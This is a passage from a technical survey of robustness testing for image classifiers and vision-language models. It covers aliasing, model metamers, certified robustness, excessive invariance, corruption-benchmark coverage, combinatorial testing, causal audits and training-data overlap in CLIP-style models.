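Gruver and colleagues attribute most of these errors to aliasing, in which detail too fine for the grid of features appears as a false, coarser pattern. When the image moves, this pattern moves by the wrong amount. Tests that shift images by whole pixels miss the part of the error that comes from the nonlinear steps.

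Among 410 classifiers, the more accurate ones generally had lower errors. Transformers and convolutional networks of equal accuracy did not differ significantly in error, although convolution is meant to handle shifts. Larger models, more data and better training reduced the error more than Zhang's blurring did. These factors also raise accuracy, so the correlation doesn't show that a lower error makes a classifier more accurate.

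The derivative describes only tiny changes to the images in the sample, so a classifier could be stable near an upright photograph and still fail after a 20-degree rotation. The team found similar trends with shifts of up to 10 pixels, but such shifts are still very different from a new viewpoint. Errors were also larger on medical images than on ImageNet photographs, so a low error on familiar images doesn't guarantee a low error on unfamiliar ones. The size of the error also doesn't show how many labels change. Doubling all of a classifier's raw scores would quadruple their error without changing any label.

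### Metamers

The measures so far start from a change that the tester has chosen. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) used a method that can reveal invariances nobody thought to test. They started with random noise and gradually adjusted its pixels until a chosen stage of a network responded almost exactly as it did to a photograph. The resulting image is called a model metamer of the photograph. Every later stage receives nearly the same input for both images, so the network also gives them the same label.

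People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. They recognised most of those made from early stages, but did little better than guessing on those from the last stages, many of which looked like noise. This happened with all ten standard image classifiers in the test, and results were similar for networks trained without labels.

A metamer shows that a network has discarded differences that matter to people. The network may still work on photographs, because a camera is unlikely to produce that particular noise. Like people, other networks often failed to recognise the metamers, so many of these invariances are specific to one network and not necessary for recognising objects.

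Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist tiny changes designed to fool it, made the metamers easier for people to recognise, but never as easy as photographs. Among 25 networks trained this way, resistance to such changes was not significantly correlated with how recognisable the metamers were, so testing for one can't replace testing for the other.

The method used to make the images also affects how recognisable they are. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) matched several networks at once and obtained recognisable pictures even from late stages. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a different search that found images further from the original photograph than metamers are. When these images came from the late stages of ordinary networks, other classifiers recognised them much more often than they recognised metamers.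 A single metamer is only one example from a large set of images that a network treats alike.

### Proving that an answer cannot change

A tester who tries every whole degree of rotation can miss a failure at 7.3 degrees. Certified robustness rules out such failures by proving that no rotation within a stated range changes the label.

In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) calculated an upper and a lower limit for every pixel as an image rotates, then followed these limits through the network. If the score for "mug" is always at least 2.1 and every other score is at most 1.8, no angle in the range can change the label. If the limits overlap, the image remains uncertified, even though there may be no angle that changes its label. Splitting the range into smaller pieces tightens the limits. On handwritten digits, using 1-degree instead of 6-degree pieces raised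 the share of certified images from 86% to 98%.

Li and colleagues instead used randomised smoothing, in which a classifier labels many randomly altered copies of an image and the most probable label is chosen. If that label is sufficiently more probable than the others, no change within a given range can alter the result. This guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence and applies to the combined classifier, not the original one.

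| Images | Change | Method | Certified correct | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Rotation up to 30° | Pixel limits | 98% | 0.4 s |
| Tiny photographs (CIFAR-10) | Rotation up to 10° | Pixel limits | 65% | 1.9 s |
| Small photographs (TinyImageNet) | Rotation up to 5° | Pixel limits | 18% | 3.7 s |
| ImageNet photographs | Rotation up to 30° | Smoothing | 30.4% | About 200–2,000 s |
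| ImageNet photographs | Brightness shift up to 40% | Smoothing | 70.0% | About 200–2,000 s |

Certification can also reduce accuracy. The smoothed classifier for rotation scored 46.2% on unaltered ImageNet photographs, compared with 74.4% for the ordinary one. When Li and colleagues searched for harmful rotations, the two scored almost the same, at 37.8% and 37.0%. Smoothing therefore provided a guarantee but hardly any extra measured robustness to rotation. The loss of accuracy was much smaller for brightness, where the smoothed classifier scored 72.2% on unaltered photographs.

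The share of images that can be certified can fall quickly as the range widens. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), doubling the strength of a shear, which slants the image, cut the number of certified images from 76 to 4 out of 100. Each proof had a 20-minute limit, so some of the other 96 may have needed more time.

Robustness to camera movement is harder to certify than robustness to rotation of a finished picture, because the effect of camera movement depends on the shape of the scene. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) simplifies the problem by treating the scene as flat, which is reasonable for a runway. For a classifier that detects whether a runway is visible, its method certified 16% of images for camera shifts of 10 centimetres and only 1% for rotations of 1 degree. The classifier was not trained specifically for robustness,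 and it may still classify uncertified images correctly under these movements.

### Certifying a colour change

Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, certified accuracy when the red, green and blue channels change by different factors, as they roughly do behind a coloured filter. Their method tints each image at random before classifying it. The guarantee limits the loss of average accuracy:

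accuracy loss ≤ erf(*ε* / (2√2 *σ*))

Here *ε* is the average strength of the tint in the test images, *σ* is the spread of the random tints and erf is a standard function that rises from 0 to 1. Multiplying the channels by 2ᵃ, 2ᵇ and 2ᶜ gives a tint strength of at most √(*a*² + *b*² + *c*²). The strength can be lower because changes in overall brightness don't count towards it.

Suppose *σ* is 0.8 and the classifier is right 85% of the time on randomly tinted images. An average strength of 0.2 can lower accuracy by at most 10 points, so the guaranteed accuracy is 75%. The bluish filter with factors of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 has a strength of 1.13 if it multiplies the stored pixel values. Accuracy could then fall by up to 52 points, which lowers the guarantee to 33%. The actual accuracy could be much higher.

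The guarantee concerns averages, so it doesn't rule out the kind of instability in the table of 100 photographs, where many individual verdicts change. An average tint strength of 0.2 could also come from a strength of 2 on a tenth of the images and no tint on the rest.

Another version of the method gives the network one randomly chosen channel. It guaranteed 87.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for any strength of tint, probably because dividing a channel by its own brightest value cancels the tint. This works for recognising cats and lorries but, like greyscale, it can fail when the answer depends on colour.

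A certificate covers only the changes described by its formula. A formula that scales each channel separately leaves out shadows, reflections in the glass and a second lamp. Rounding pixel values also matters, and *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations* (2021) had to account for rounding errors in its guarantee for gamma correction, a common brightness adjustment.

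Li and colleagues' results show that a certificate predicts little about accuracy under other conditions. They certified one classifier for combinations of blur, shift, brightness and contrast on 32.8% of ImageNet photographs, and a classifier trained with AugMix on none. Yet the AugMix classifier was more accurate on the strongest corruptions in ImageNet-C, which include fog, snow and frost (25.7% versus 21.9%).

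### When a model ignores too much

A traffic-light classifier that always outputs "green" is perfectly invariant to fog, tints and camera angle, but its output also stays the same when the light turns red. This is excessive invariance, in which a model's output doesn't change when the correct answer does. The robot model that Watanabe and colleagues trained on random hues had a milder form of the problem when it confused red and blue balls.

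Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, found that networks can be both too sensitive to irrelevant changes and too insensitive to relevant ones. They partly blame the usual training objective, which doesn't push a network to use all the features that bear on the answer. If the handle is enough to identify every mug in the training set, training does little to make the network learn anything else about mugs.

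Training for robustness can make this worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that classifiers trained to resist small pixel changes were more likely than ordinary ones to miss changes that altered the true label. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes similar tests on handwritten digits, in which small edits turned, for example, a 3 into a 5. A robust classifier's labels matched people's on 60% of the digits altered by a program, but on only 12% of those altered by hand. More robust classifiers disagreed with people more often.

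These digits were deliberately difficult, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary photographs, but they show why a test of invariance also needs images in which the correct answer changes. Suppose one model keeps its answer in 95 of 100 pairs of images that differ only in tint, and correctly changes it in 90 of 100 pairs in which the traffic light itself changes. A second model keeps its answer in all 100 tint pairs but correctly changes it in only 5 of the others. A test that used only the tint pairs would rank the second model higher.

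## Finding the conditions and combinations a benchmark leaves out

A benchmark doesn't need to contain every condition if robustness to one carries over to another. A classifier that is robust to one kind of camera noise is usually robust to other kinds, so a second noise test adds little. But a good result on noise is much weaker evidence that the classifier will recognize a mug half hidden behind a laptop. Researchers can find the gaps in a benchmark by measuring how far robustness to the conditions it includes carries over to others.

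### The overlap score

*Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* turns this idea into a number. To calculate the overlap between fog and blur, for example, researchers train three copies of the same network. One learns from ordinary photographs, one from an even mix of ordinary and foggy photographs, and one from an even mix of ordinary and blurred photographs. The researchers then calculate each network's robustness score on foggy and on blurred test images:

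overlap = ½ × [*G*(fog → blur) / *G*(blur → blur) + *G*(blur → fog) / *G*(fog → fog)]

Here *G*(fog → blur) is how much training on fog raises the robustness score on blurred images, compared with ordinary training. Suppose training on fog raises the score on foggy images by 0.40, and training on blur raises it by 0.10. On blurred images, training on blur raises the score by 0.45, and training on fog raises it by 0.15. The two ratios are 0.15 / 0.45 = 0.33 and 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25, so the overlap, which is their average, is about 0.29. An overlap of 0 means that, on average, training on one corruption gives no protection against the other. Negative results also count as 0.

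The average doesn't show whether the benefit is mostly in one direction. If training on fog protected fully against blur but training on blur did nothing against fog, the overlap would be 0.5, the same as if each gave half of the possible protection against the other. The score is also unreliable for mild corruptions. If an ordinary network already handles a small change in brightness almost perfectly, the numerator and denominator of the ratio are both tiny, so chance can change the result a lot.

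The team calculated the overlap between all fifteen corruptions in ImageNet-C, which took thirty trained networks and two weeks on one graphics processor. Two network designs gave very similar results. Corruptions that damage fine detail, such as noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression, overlapped a lot. A network that handles one of them well therefore tends to do better on several others, which adds to the weight that noise and blur already have in the benchmark's average.

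The team also looked for corruptions that overlapped with none of the benchmark's fifteen, and found two. The first, border, paints the edges of the image a single shade to a depth of 10 to 45 pixels. The second, obstruction, places a blank square 50 to 120 pixels wide at a random position, covering between 5% and 29% of a 224-by-224-pixel image.

Robustness to all fifteen corruptions together might help even if the overlap with each one separately is zero. The team therefore tested four networks that earlier studies had found robust to ImageNet-C. The table gives their corruption errors (lower is better).

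| Network | Noise, blur and pixelation | Other seven corruptions | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| SIN+IN | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

Three of the four methods did worse than the ordinary network on both new corruptions. DeepAugment, which distorts training images by altering their features inside a network, had the lowest errors on ImageNet-C and the highest on border and obstruction. AugMix was slightly better than the ordinary network on border and equal on obstruction. A method can therefore improve robustness to ImageNet-C's corruptions without reducing robustness to these two, but testing on ImageNet-C alone doesn't show whether it has.

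Lower accuracy on clean images could explain part of the three networks' losses, but not why the same networks improved so much on noise and blur.

### Six groups of corruptions

In *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021), Laugros, Caplier and Ospici then applied their overlap score to a longer list of 40 corruptions and used a clustering program to sort them into six groups. Five groups have an obvious theme: changes in geometry, blur, lighting, fine-grained damage and colour. The sixth is a mixture.

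To check the groups, they measured how much accuracy 21 models lost under each corruption, then correlated the losses for each pair of corruptions across the models. The average correlation was 0.67 for corruptions in the same group and 0.10 for corruptions in different groups, where 1 would mean that the losses rose and fell together exactly and 0 would mean no such relationship.

Lighting and colour fell into different groups, so a model that does well on the lighting group, which changes brightness and contrast, may still do badly when colours change. But the colour group consists of computed distortions such as colour jitter, and it's unclear how well these represent light from a coloured lamp.

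Laugros and colleagues also tested which selections of corruptions best predicted the models' losses on five existing collections of difficult photographs and drawings. Sets of six corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 with those losses when they came from only two groups, and 0.72 when they included one from each of the six groups. ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P had correlations between 0.65 and 0.70, so six varied corruptions can predict these losses at least as well as ImageNet-C's fifteen. When the team replaced some corruptions in sets of twelve so that a few groups dominated, the correlation fell from 0.74 to as low as 0.68.

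The selections did not improve predictions for every collection. For ObjectNet, which has unusual viewpoints and backgrounds, the best-balanced sets scored 0.80, slightly lower than ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P.

The correlation of 0.80 may arise partly because the 21 models differ in size, design and training data, and a model that has learned from many more images often does better on both tests. It therefore doesn't show that ImageNet-C covers viewpoint, or that making a particular model more robust to fog would help it recognise a chair from behind. The overlap score is better evidence of whether one kind of robustness improves another, because the networks it compares differ only in the corruption used for training.

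### When training resembles the test

Researchers usually exclude a benchmark's corruptions from training so that the test measures robustness to something new. This precaution is too weak if training still includes changes that look much the same. For example, overlaying several slightly shifted copies of a photograph produces something like motion blur. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) found in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that networks trained on such overlays handled motion blur much better than an ordinary network, while those trained on overlaid colour changes did no better.

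To study this more widely, they combined nine simple image changes in all 512 possible ways and trained a network on each combination. To measure similarity, they recorded how far each change moved, on average, the features of a separate network trained only on ordinary images. They counted a training method as close to a corruption if at least one of its many random variants moved the features in nearly the same way.

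For 12 of 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between this distance and the error rate was above 0.6, so networks generally made fewer mistakes when their training images were more similar to the test images. Brightness was an exception, perhaps because it varies so much between ordinary photographs. A small share of similar training images could be enough. In one experiment, a network handled impulse noise well until the share of noisy training images had fallen almost to zero.

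Mintun and colleagues then built ImageNet-C-bar to differ from ImageNet-C as much as possible. From 30 new corruptions, they selected the ten furthest from the original fifteen. The ten include sparkles, a checkerboard and several patterned noises. They set the severities so that an ordinary ResNet-50 had about the same error rate on both tests, 58.1% on ImageNet-C and 57.7% on the new one.

Every special training method did worse on the new test, ImageNet-C-bar, than on ImageNet-C. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of training images, lowered the error by 8.8 points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.1 on ImageNet-C-bar. AugMix's improvement shrank from 8.9 points to 5.3. The combination of DeepAugment and AugMix did best on both tests, with errors of 41.0% on ImageNet-C and 48.3% on ImageNet-C-bar. Methods that change training images in a wide variety of ways generally kept more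 of their improvement, probably because a new corruption is more likely to resemble at least one of those changes.

Five other robust models, which did not get their robustness mainly from altered training images, showed no consistent decline, so the new test wasn't simply harder. But the averages depend heavily on a few corruptions. Without the checkerboard and one type of noise, Patch Gaussian's error would have been 57.2%, almost the same as the ordinary network's 57.4%.

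These results also weaken a common check for wider robustness, which uses the four extra corruptions supplied with ImageNet-C. *BIRD* (2025), for example, describes a method for passing robustness from one network to another. Its teacher networks learned to handle the main fifteen corruptions, and the extra four served as the unfamiliar test. Mintun and colleagues point out that the extra four resemble the main set. Speckle noise, for instance, is similar to the three kinds of noise in the main set, so it is not really new to a network trained on them. A stricter test would hold back corruptions known to be unlike those used in training.

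### What six benchmarks vary

The table shows how each of six tests covers ten conditions. "Tested" means the test deliberately varies the condition, and "proxy" means it varies something similar instead. "Absent" means it does neither, although the condition may still appear in some images by accident. For ImageNet-C, the table counts only the fifteen main corruptions.

| Condition | ImageNet-C | Afifi and Brown | ObjectNet | ImageNet-X | Ibrahim and colleagues | SNAP |
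|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light intensity | Proxy | Absent | Absent | Proxy | Absent | Tested |
| Light colour | Absent | Proxy | Absent | Absent | Tested | Absent |
| Tinted filter | Absent | Proxy | Absent | Absent | Proxy | Absent |
| Tint on part of the image | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Shadow | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Occlusion | Absent | Absent | Absent | Tested | Absent | Absent |
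| Viewpoint | Absent | Absent | Tested | Proxy | Proxy | Absent |
| Exposure | Proxy | Absent | Absent | Proxy | Absent | Tested |
| Dirt on the lens | Proxy | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Background | Absent | Absent | Tested | Tested | Tested | Absent |

Some of these entries are judgement calls. Occlusion counts as absent from ImageNet-C because the blank square did not overlap with either snow or frost, although both hide a few pixels. Frost is a proxy for dirt on the lens, since both sit in front of the whole scene. In ImageNet-X, annotators marked photographs as darker or brighter than usual, but nobody can reliably tell dim lighting from a short exposure from the picture alone. Ibrahim and colleagues turned the object rather than moving the camera, so their test is only a proxy for a new viewpoint.

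None of the six tests deliberately adds a shadow or tints part of the image. Other tests fill some gaps. LIBERO-Plus varies shadows in simulated robot scenes, although it may change the lamp's colour at the same time, and VLM-RobustBench uses masks to approximate occlusion. The clearest remaining omission is a tint on part of the image, as when the edge of a pair of sunglasses crosses the lens.

### Why conditions go missing

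Cost explains many of the omissions, since corrupting labelled photographs is much cheaper than taking new ones. But it can't explain the omission of blank squares or simple tints, because a blank square is as easy to compute as noise and a simple tint takes three multiplications per pixel.

Researchers also reuse one another's lists of test conditions. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025), a study of basic visual abilities in VLMs, took its noise, blur and snow from earlier benchmarks. It left out many other common corruptions because VLMs already handle them fairly well. Reusing a list makes results easier to compare, but the new benchmark then misses the same conditions as the old one.

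Choosing corruptions for a particular use doesn't necessarily reveal the conditions a benchmark leaves out. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) presents DeepBench, in which a language model reads a description of where a vision model will be used and picks suitable corruptions. The language model can pick only from an existing list, which researchers can extend, so a description of a factory with orange lamps can't lead to an orange-light test unless somebody has added one.

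Other conditions are lost before anyone builds a benchmark. People tend to throw away photographs with a strong colour cast, for example. *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness* (Drenkow, Paul and colleagues, 2026) adds that public datasets often exclude difficult conditions and remove the record of camera settings, for reasons that include privacy and storage. Without those settings, a researcher may have no way to find the badly exposed photographs that remain or to learn what went wrong.

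### Covering every pair

Testing each missing condition on its own still leaves combinations untested. A model might recognise a mug under red light and when a laptop hides half of it, yet fail when both happen at once. Five conditions with four settings each have 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. A covering array is a much smaller set of cases that includes every possible pair of settings at least once. The table shows one for three conditions with two settings each.

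| Case | Light | Mug | Viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White | Fully visible | Front |
| 2 | White | Half hidden | Above |
| 3 | Red | Fully visible | Above |
| 4 | Red | Half hidden | Front |

Any two columns together contain all four pairs of settings. The array uses four cases instead of eight, but none of them has a half-hidden mug under red light from above.

Covering every pair of settings for five conditions with four settings each takes at least 16 cases, because any two conditions have 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of settings and each case covers only one of them. Five conditions form ten pairs, so there are 160 pairs of settings in total. Each case covers ten of these, so 16 cases are enough if they are chosen so that no pair repeats. The same 16 cases cover only a quarter of the 640 possible combinations of three settings.

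Simple arithmetic can produce a set of test cases that covers every pair of settings. Suppose there are four conditions with three settings each, numbered 0, 1 and 2. The first two conditions, *a* and *b*, take all nine pairs of values. The third is the remainder of *a* + *b* after division by 3, and the fourth is the remainder of *a* + 2*b*. Any two of the four numbers determine *a* and *b*, so for any two conditions, each pair of settings occurs exactly once in the nine cases. Conditions with four settings need a different kind of arithmetic, because doubling 1 and doubling 3 leave the same remainder after division by 4.

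The reduction in tests grows quickly with the size of the system. Bryce, Lei and colleagues give the example of a system with 20 factors at five levels each. It has more than 95 trillion combinations, but as few as 45 tests cover every pair of levels from different factors.

The case for testing pairs comes from ordinary software. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2016) summarise studies in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that one or two factors caused most failures, and that progressively fewer failures required three, four or more. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, all or nearly all failures involve at most six factors.

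Vision models may not follow the same rule. A software fault usually appears whenever particular settings occur together, but a classifier gets some images right and others wrong under almost any condition. Failures in a covering array are also hard to trace. If accuracy drops in case 4, the cause could be the red light, the hidden half or the combination, and the array has no case in which only one of them changes, so testers also need to run each change on its own.

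### Predicting and searching for bad combinations

If changes to an image affected a model's accuracy independently, testers could multiply its accuracies under each change instead of testing combinations. *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) gives the example of a model that is right on 90%, 80% and 70% of images under three separate changes. Under independence, its accuracy with all three would be 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%.

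This calculation works only for a model that is nearly perfect on unaltered images. If a model scores 82% on clean photographs and none of the three changes affects it, multiplying the accuracies predicts 55% instead of the correct 82%. Multiplying the robustness scores and then multiplying by the clean accuracy avoids this error. The prediction will still be too low if the same difficult images fail under every change, and too high if the changes make each other worse.

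The team's main method doesn't assume independence. Three changes at six levels each, counting "none" as a level, give 216 combinations. The team ran the 91 that involve at most two changes and used the results to train a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict accuracy for the other 125. Across four vision tasks and one language task, the predicted average accuracy over those 125 combinations was off by less than 7 points, and the method needed 60–80% fewer model runs than full testing. The error was larger when all three changes were at level 3 or above, where a developer would most want an accurate figure, and reached 10.9 points for one task.

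Another approach is to search for combinations that greatly reduce a model's accuracy while leaving the image close to the original. *TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) does this. If one combination lowers accuracy by 30 points and another lowers it by 25 while damaging the image more, the second adds little. *TESTNAV* keeps every combination that no other one beats in this way, a set called the Pareto front.

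To check the search, the team ran all 1,296 combinations of speckle noise, glass blur, brightness and pixelation on 10,000 small photographs. The front included cases with one, two, three and four changes, so a test limited to pairs would have missed some of them. Across the image, text and code tasks, the search had to run between 36% and 89% of all combinations to find the fronts, a modest saving at best. The team measured image damage with formulas that compare pixels or features, but a high similarity score doesn't guarantee that a person could still recognise the object.

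### Image and text changes together

A VLM can also face a poor image and a badly typed question at the same time. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) examines this with 1,500 questions about photographs. The images were altered with blur, noise, JPEG compression, brightness or contrast, and the questions with typing errors, letters replaced by neighbouring keys, misread characters, odd spacing or odd capitals. Each change had four strengths, which gave 20 image changes, 20 text changes and 400 combinations of the two.

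In one example, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "black" when the image was slightly blurred and also when the question contained a few misread characters. With both changes at once, it answered "brown".

Wan and Wang then considered only the questions that a model answered correctly in their original form and under all 40 single changes. The table gives the results for the two Qwen models.

| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
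|---|---|---|
| Questions that passed every single change | 540 | 658 |
| Share of these that failed at least one combination | 28.7% | 25.8% |
| Share of all their combination tests that failed | 0.51% | 0.42% |

The failure rate was about half a percent, which would look excellent in an ordinary report, but more than a quarter of the questions that had looked safe failed at least once. That share is much higher than the failure rate because each question had 400 chances to fail. The failures were also concentrated, with about seven for each affected question. If the same number of failures had been spread at random, they would have affected more than 80% of the questions.

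Random variation in the answers explains little of this, since about 90% of the failed tests failed again when the team reran them. Grading mistakes explain somewhat more. The team reviewed 71 failures by hand and judged 57 valid after allowing for synonyms and disputed answers, so the true share of affected questions may be a little lower.

Testing only the strongest changes also missed failures. Of the questions that also passed all 25 combinations at full strength, 14.1% failed at another setting for Qwen2.5-VL and 11.4% for Qwen3-VL. One reason is that raising the strength can alter the change itself. Typing errors can fall on different letters at each strength, and an image that gets brighter at one level may get darker at the next.

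The study also compared ways of choosing 25 combinations per question. Testing the strongest combinations first found 65–68% of the affected questions for the Qwen models. Covering arrays, which spread their tests evenly, including over mild settings that rarely cause failures, found only 53–57%. A list based on where other models had failed found the most, about 80%, but it requires complete results from those models.

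M3-Test never combines two image changes, so it can't show what happens when a dark photograph is also blurred. It also leaves out coloured light, filters, shadows, occlusion and viewpoint. Both Qwen models are small, and larger ones may be more robust.

### Causal audits

A tester in a studio can change one lamp and keep everything else the same, but in ordinary photographs several conditions often change together. For example, a camera raises its ISO setting in a dim room, so noisy photographs are often dark as well. A tester who simply compares error rates across ISO settings will then attribute to ISO errors that the darkness caused.

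Suppose a classifier's accuracy depends on the light and the ISO as follows, with 100 photographs by day and 100 by night.

| | Low ISO | High ISO |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 90% (80 photographs) | 85% (20 photographs) |
| Night | 70% (20 photographs) | 65% (80 photographs) |

Overall, the classifier is right on 86% of the low-ISO photographs and 69% of the high-ISO ones, a gap of 17 points. The gap is only 5 points among photographs taken by day, and also 5 points among those taken at night, so the other 12 points come from the difference in lighting between the low-ISO and high-ISO photographs.

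The causal audits of Drenkow and colleagues apply this correction to many conditions at once. The tester first draws a diagram with an arrow from each condition to whatever it affects, such as from light to ISO and from both to the image. Standard rules of causal inference then determine which conditions to hold fixed. The quantity of interest is the average causal effect:

effect = E[*M* | do(*V* = new)] − E[*M* | do(*V* = old)]

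Here *M* is the model's accuracy and *V* is the condition. The term do(*V* = new) represents an imaginary experiment that sets *V* to the new value for every photograph, regardless of the lighting. To estimate the effect, the tester trains a random forest to predict from the recorded conditions whether the model will be right. The tester then runs the forest twice on each photograph's conditions, once with the old value of *V* and once with the new, and averages the differences between the two predictions.

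The team checked the method on ten simulated settings, each with five corruptions whose severities depended on one another. Because the team had created the images, it could actually run the imaginary experiments and compare the results with the method's estimates, which were off by less than one percentage point on average. Leaving four arrows out of the diagram added about 0.4 points to the average error, and adding unnecessary arrows made almost no difference.

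The results show that a corruption's effect on its own can be a poor guide to its effect alongside others. Mild impulse noise alone lowered ResNet50's accuracy by 29.1 points. In two of the simulated settings, the same increase in noise lowered it by only 7.0 and 12.4 points, probably because the other corruptions had already caused many of the errors.

Audits can also reveal differences between models with similar average scores. In rendered scenes with varying light and camera settings, two models that pick out individual objects had average overlap scores of 57.8 and 57.5. A change in lighting shifted the first model's score by 12.7 points and the second's by 3.1.

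All of these tests used simulated data, because few public collections record enough about how each photograph was taken. An audit can also go wrong if it leaves out an important condition. In the ISO example, no diagram could recover the 5-point effect from the 17-point gap if nobody had recorded the light.

An average effect doesn't by itself identify a bad combination of conditions. Suppose red light doesn't change a model's score on fully visible mugs but lowers it by 40 points on half-hidden ones. If the test has equal numbers of each, the average drop is 20 points. To find the bad combination, the tester would have to calculate the effect separately for visible and half-hidden mugs, an extension that Drenkow and colleagues leave to future work.

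## When training data already contain the test conditions

Suppose two classifiers each label 85% of foggy photographs correctly. One was trained on thousands of foggy photographs, so its score shows only that it can handle fog. The other had none in its training data and must have applied what it learned in clear weather, so its score is evidence that it can cope with an unfamiliar condition.

Researchers could once check the training data to tell whether a model had generalised to damaged images or had trained on similar ones, because ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs are mostly ordinary. Many newer models learn from web collections such as LAION-400M, which has about 400 million captioned images and little filtering. Li, Klein and colleagues (*LAION-C*, 2025) searched LAION-400M for the kinds of damage in ImageNet-C and easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather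 and compression. A web-trained model's good score on ImageNet-C could therefore come from generalisation, exposure to similar images, or both.

Even ordinary photographs expose a model to some of the test conditions. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) compares a ResNet50 trained on real photographs with one trained on generated images. Shot noise, the grain seen in dim photographs, cut the first network's accuracy from 80.1% to 56.3% and the second's from 42.9% to 5.1%. The paper attributes this difference to the noise and blur already present in real photographs. This is plausible, but the network trained on generated images was also much less accurate on clean photographs, so its features may have been fragile for other reasons.

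### Removing familiar images from CLIP's training data

The best experiments on the effect of having seen the test conditions in training concern style rather than lighting, because a program can find most of the sketches in a large collection. CLIP does far better than ImageNet classifiers on sketches, paintings and other renditions, and researchers wanted to know whether this was simply because it had seen many of them in training.

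In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues found the ImageNet training image most similar to each test sketch, then deleted from CLIP's training data every web image that was even more similar to the sketch. This removed 8.3 million of 201 million images. A CLIP model trained on the remaining images scored 44.8% on the sketches, down from 50.2%. An ImageNet classifier with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would score only about 14%, so the team concluded that close matches explain little of CLIP's advantage.

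A year later, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) challenged that conclusion. Deleting pictures that resemble a test sketch of a dog leaves sketches of cats in place, and at least 6.4% of the reduced collection still consisted of renditions. This time the team removed the whole style by labelling 19,000 web images by hand, training programs to recognise natural images and renditions, and keeping 57 million images that were very probably natural. They also removed pictures in the wrong style from the test sets. The table shows the accuracy of CLIP models trained on three sets of equal size.

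| Training images | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million natural images replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Training without renditions cut accuracy on them by more than half but hardly changed accuracy on natural images. The loss was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. The remaining 17.8% accuracy on renditions is still far above chance for hundreds of categories, so CLIP does generalise to new styles, but much less than its usual scores suggest. The 17.8% may be slightly too high, because the programs were about 98% precise and may have let through a million images that weren't natural.

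The two results are compatible because they are based on different definitions of exposure. A model tested on fog might have seen a near copy of the test photograph during training, other foggy pictures of the same kind of object, or only other kinds of objects in fog. Removing the near copies does not remove the other two kinds of exposure.

### How far variety can replace exposure

*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2025) controlled which image styles CLIP models were trained on. A model trained almost entirely on photographs labelled 19.5% of test sketches correctly. Adding clip art, paintings and other styles, but no sketches, raised this to 30.1%. A model also trained on sketches of the tested categories scored 44.3%. Adding the other styles therefore closed a little under half of the gap between the first model and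 the third.

Partial exposure to the test conditions could reduce accuracy. When the team added sketches of other categories from the test's list of answers, accuracy fell from 30.1% to 28.1%, perhaps because the model learned that a sketch always shows one of those categories. Sketches of objects that weren't on the list raised accuracy to 36.9%. Ibrahim and colleagues had a similar problem when they varied the lighting in only half of their categories.

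Retraining a large model without each test condition costs too much, so Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, tried to make CLIP forget those conditions instead. They adjusted it until its features for a chosen set of pictures resembled its features for random noise. Accuracy on sketches from that set fell to 45.5%, compared with 57.2% for a model with the same extra training but no forgetting. However, average accuracy on 33 other datasets also fell, from 49.7% to 45.5%, so some of the loss on sketches probably came from general damage to the model.

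### Measuring exposure

Researchers can also count how often test conditions appear in a model's training data. In *Better Retrieval, Not Better Binding*, Guo and Wray (2026) did this for a model that finds kitchen videos matching descriptions such as "cut onion". They counted each verb, noun and verb-noun pair in the descriptions of its training videos. The model's retrieval score, out of 100, was 24.3 for pairs that appeared in training and 14.9 for new pairs of words that had each appeared separately. The score was 15.0 when one of the words was new, so training on both words separately gave no visible advantage. New pairs may also describe unusual actions that are harder to recognise, which could lower their scores.

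A similar count for lighting would have to record how often mugs appear under orange light, not just how often mugs and orange light each appear. This would be harder because captions name objects far more often than light sources. A program would have to judge the lighting from each picture, and a tint has no sharp boundary like the one between a photograph and a sketch.

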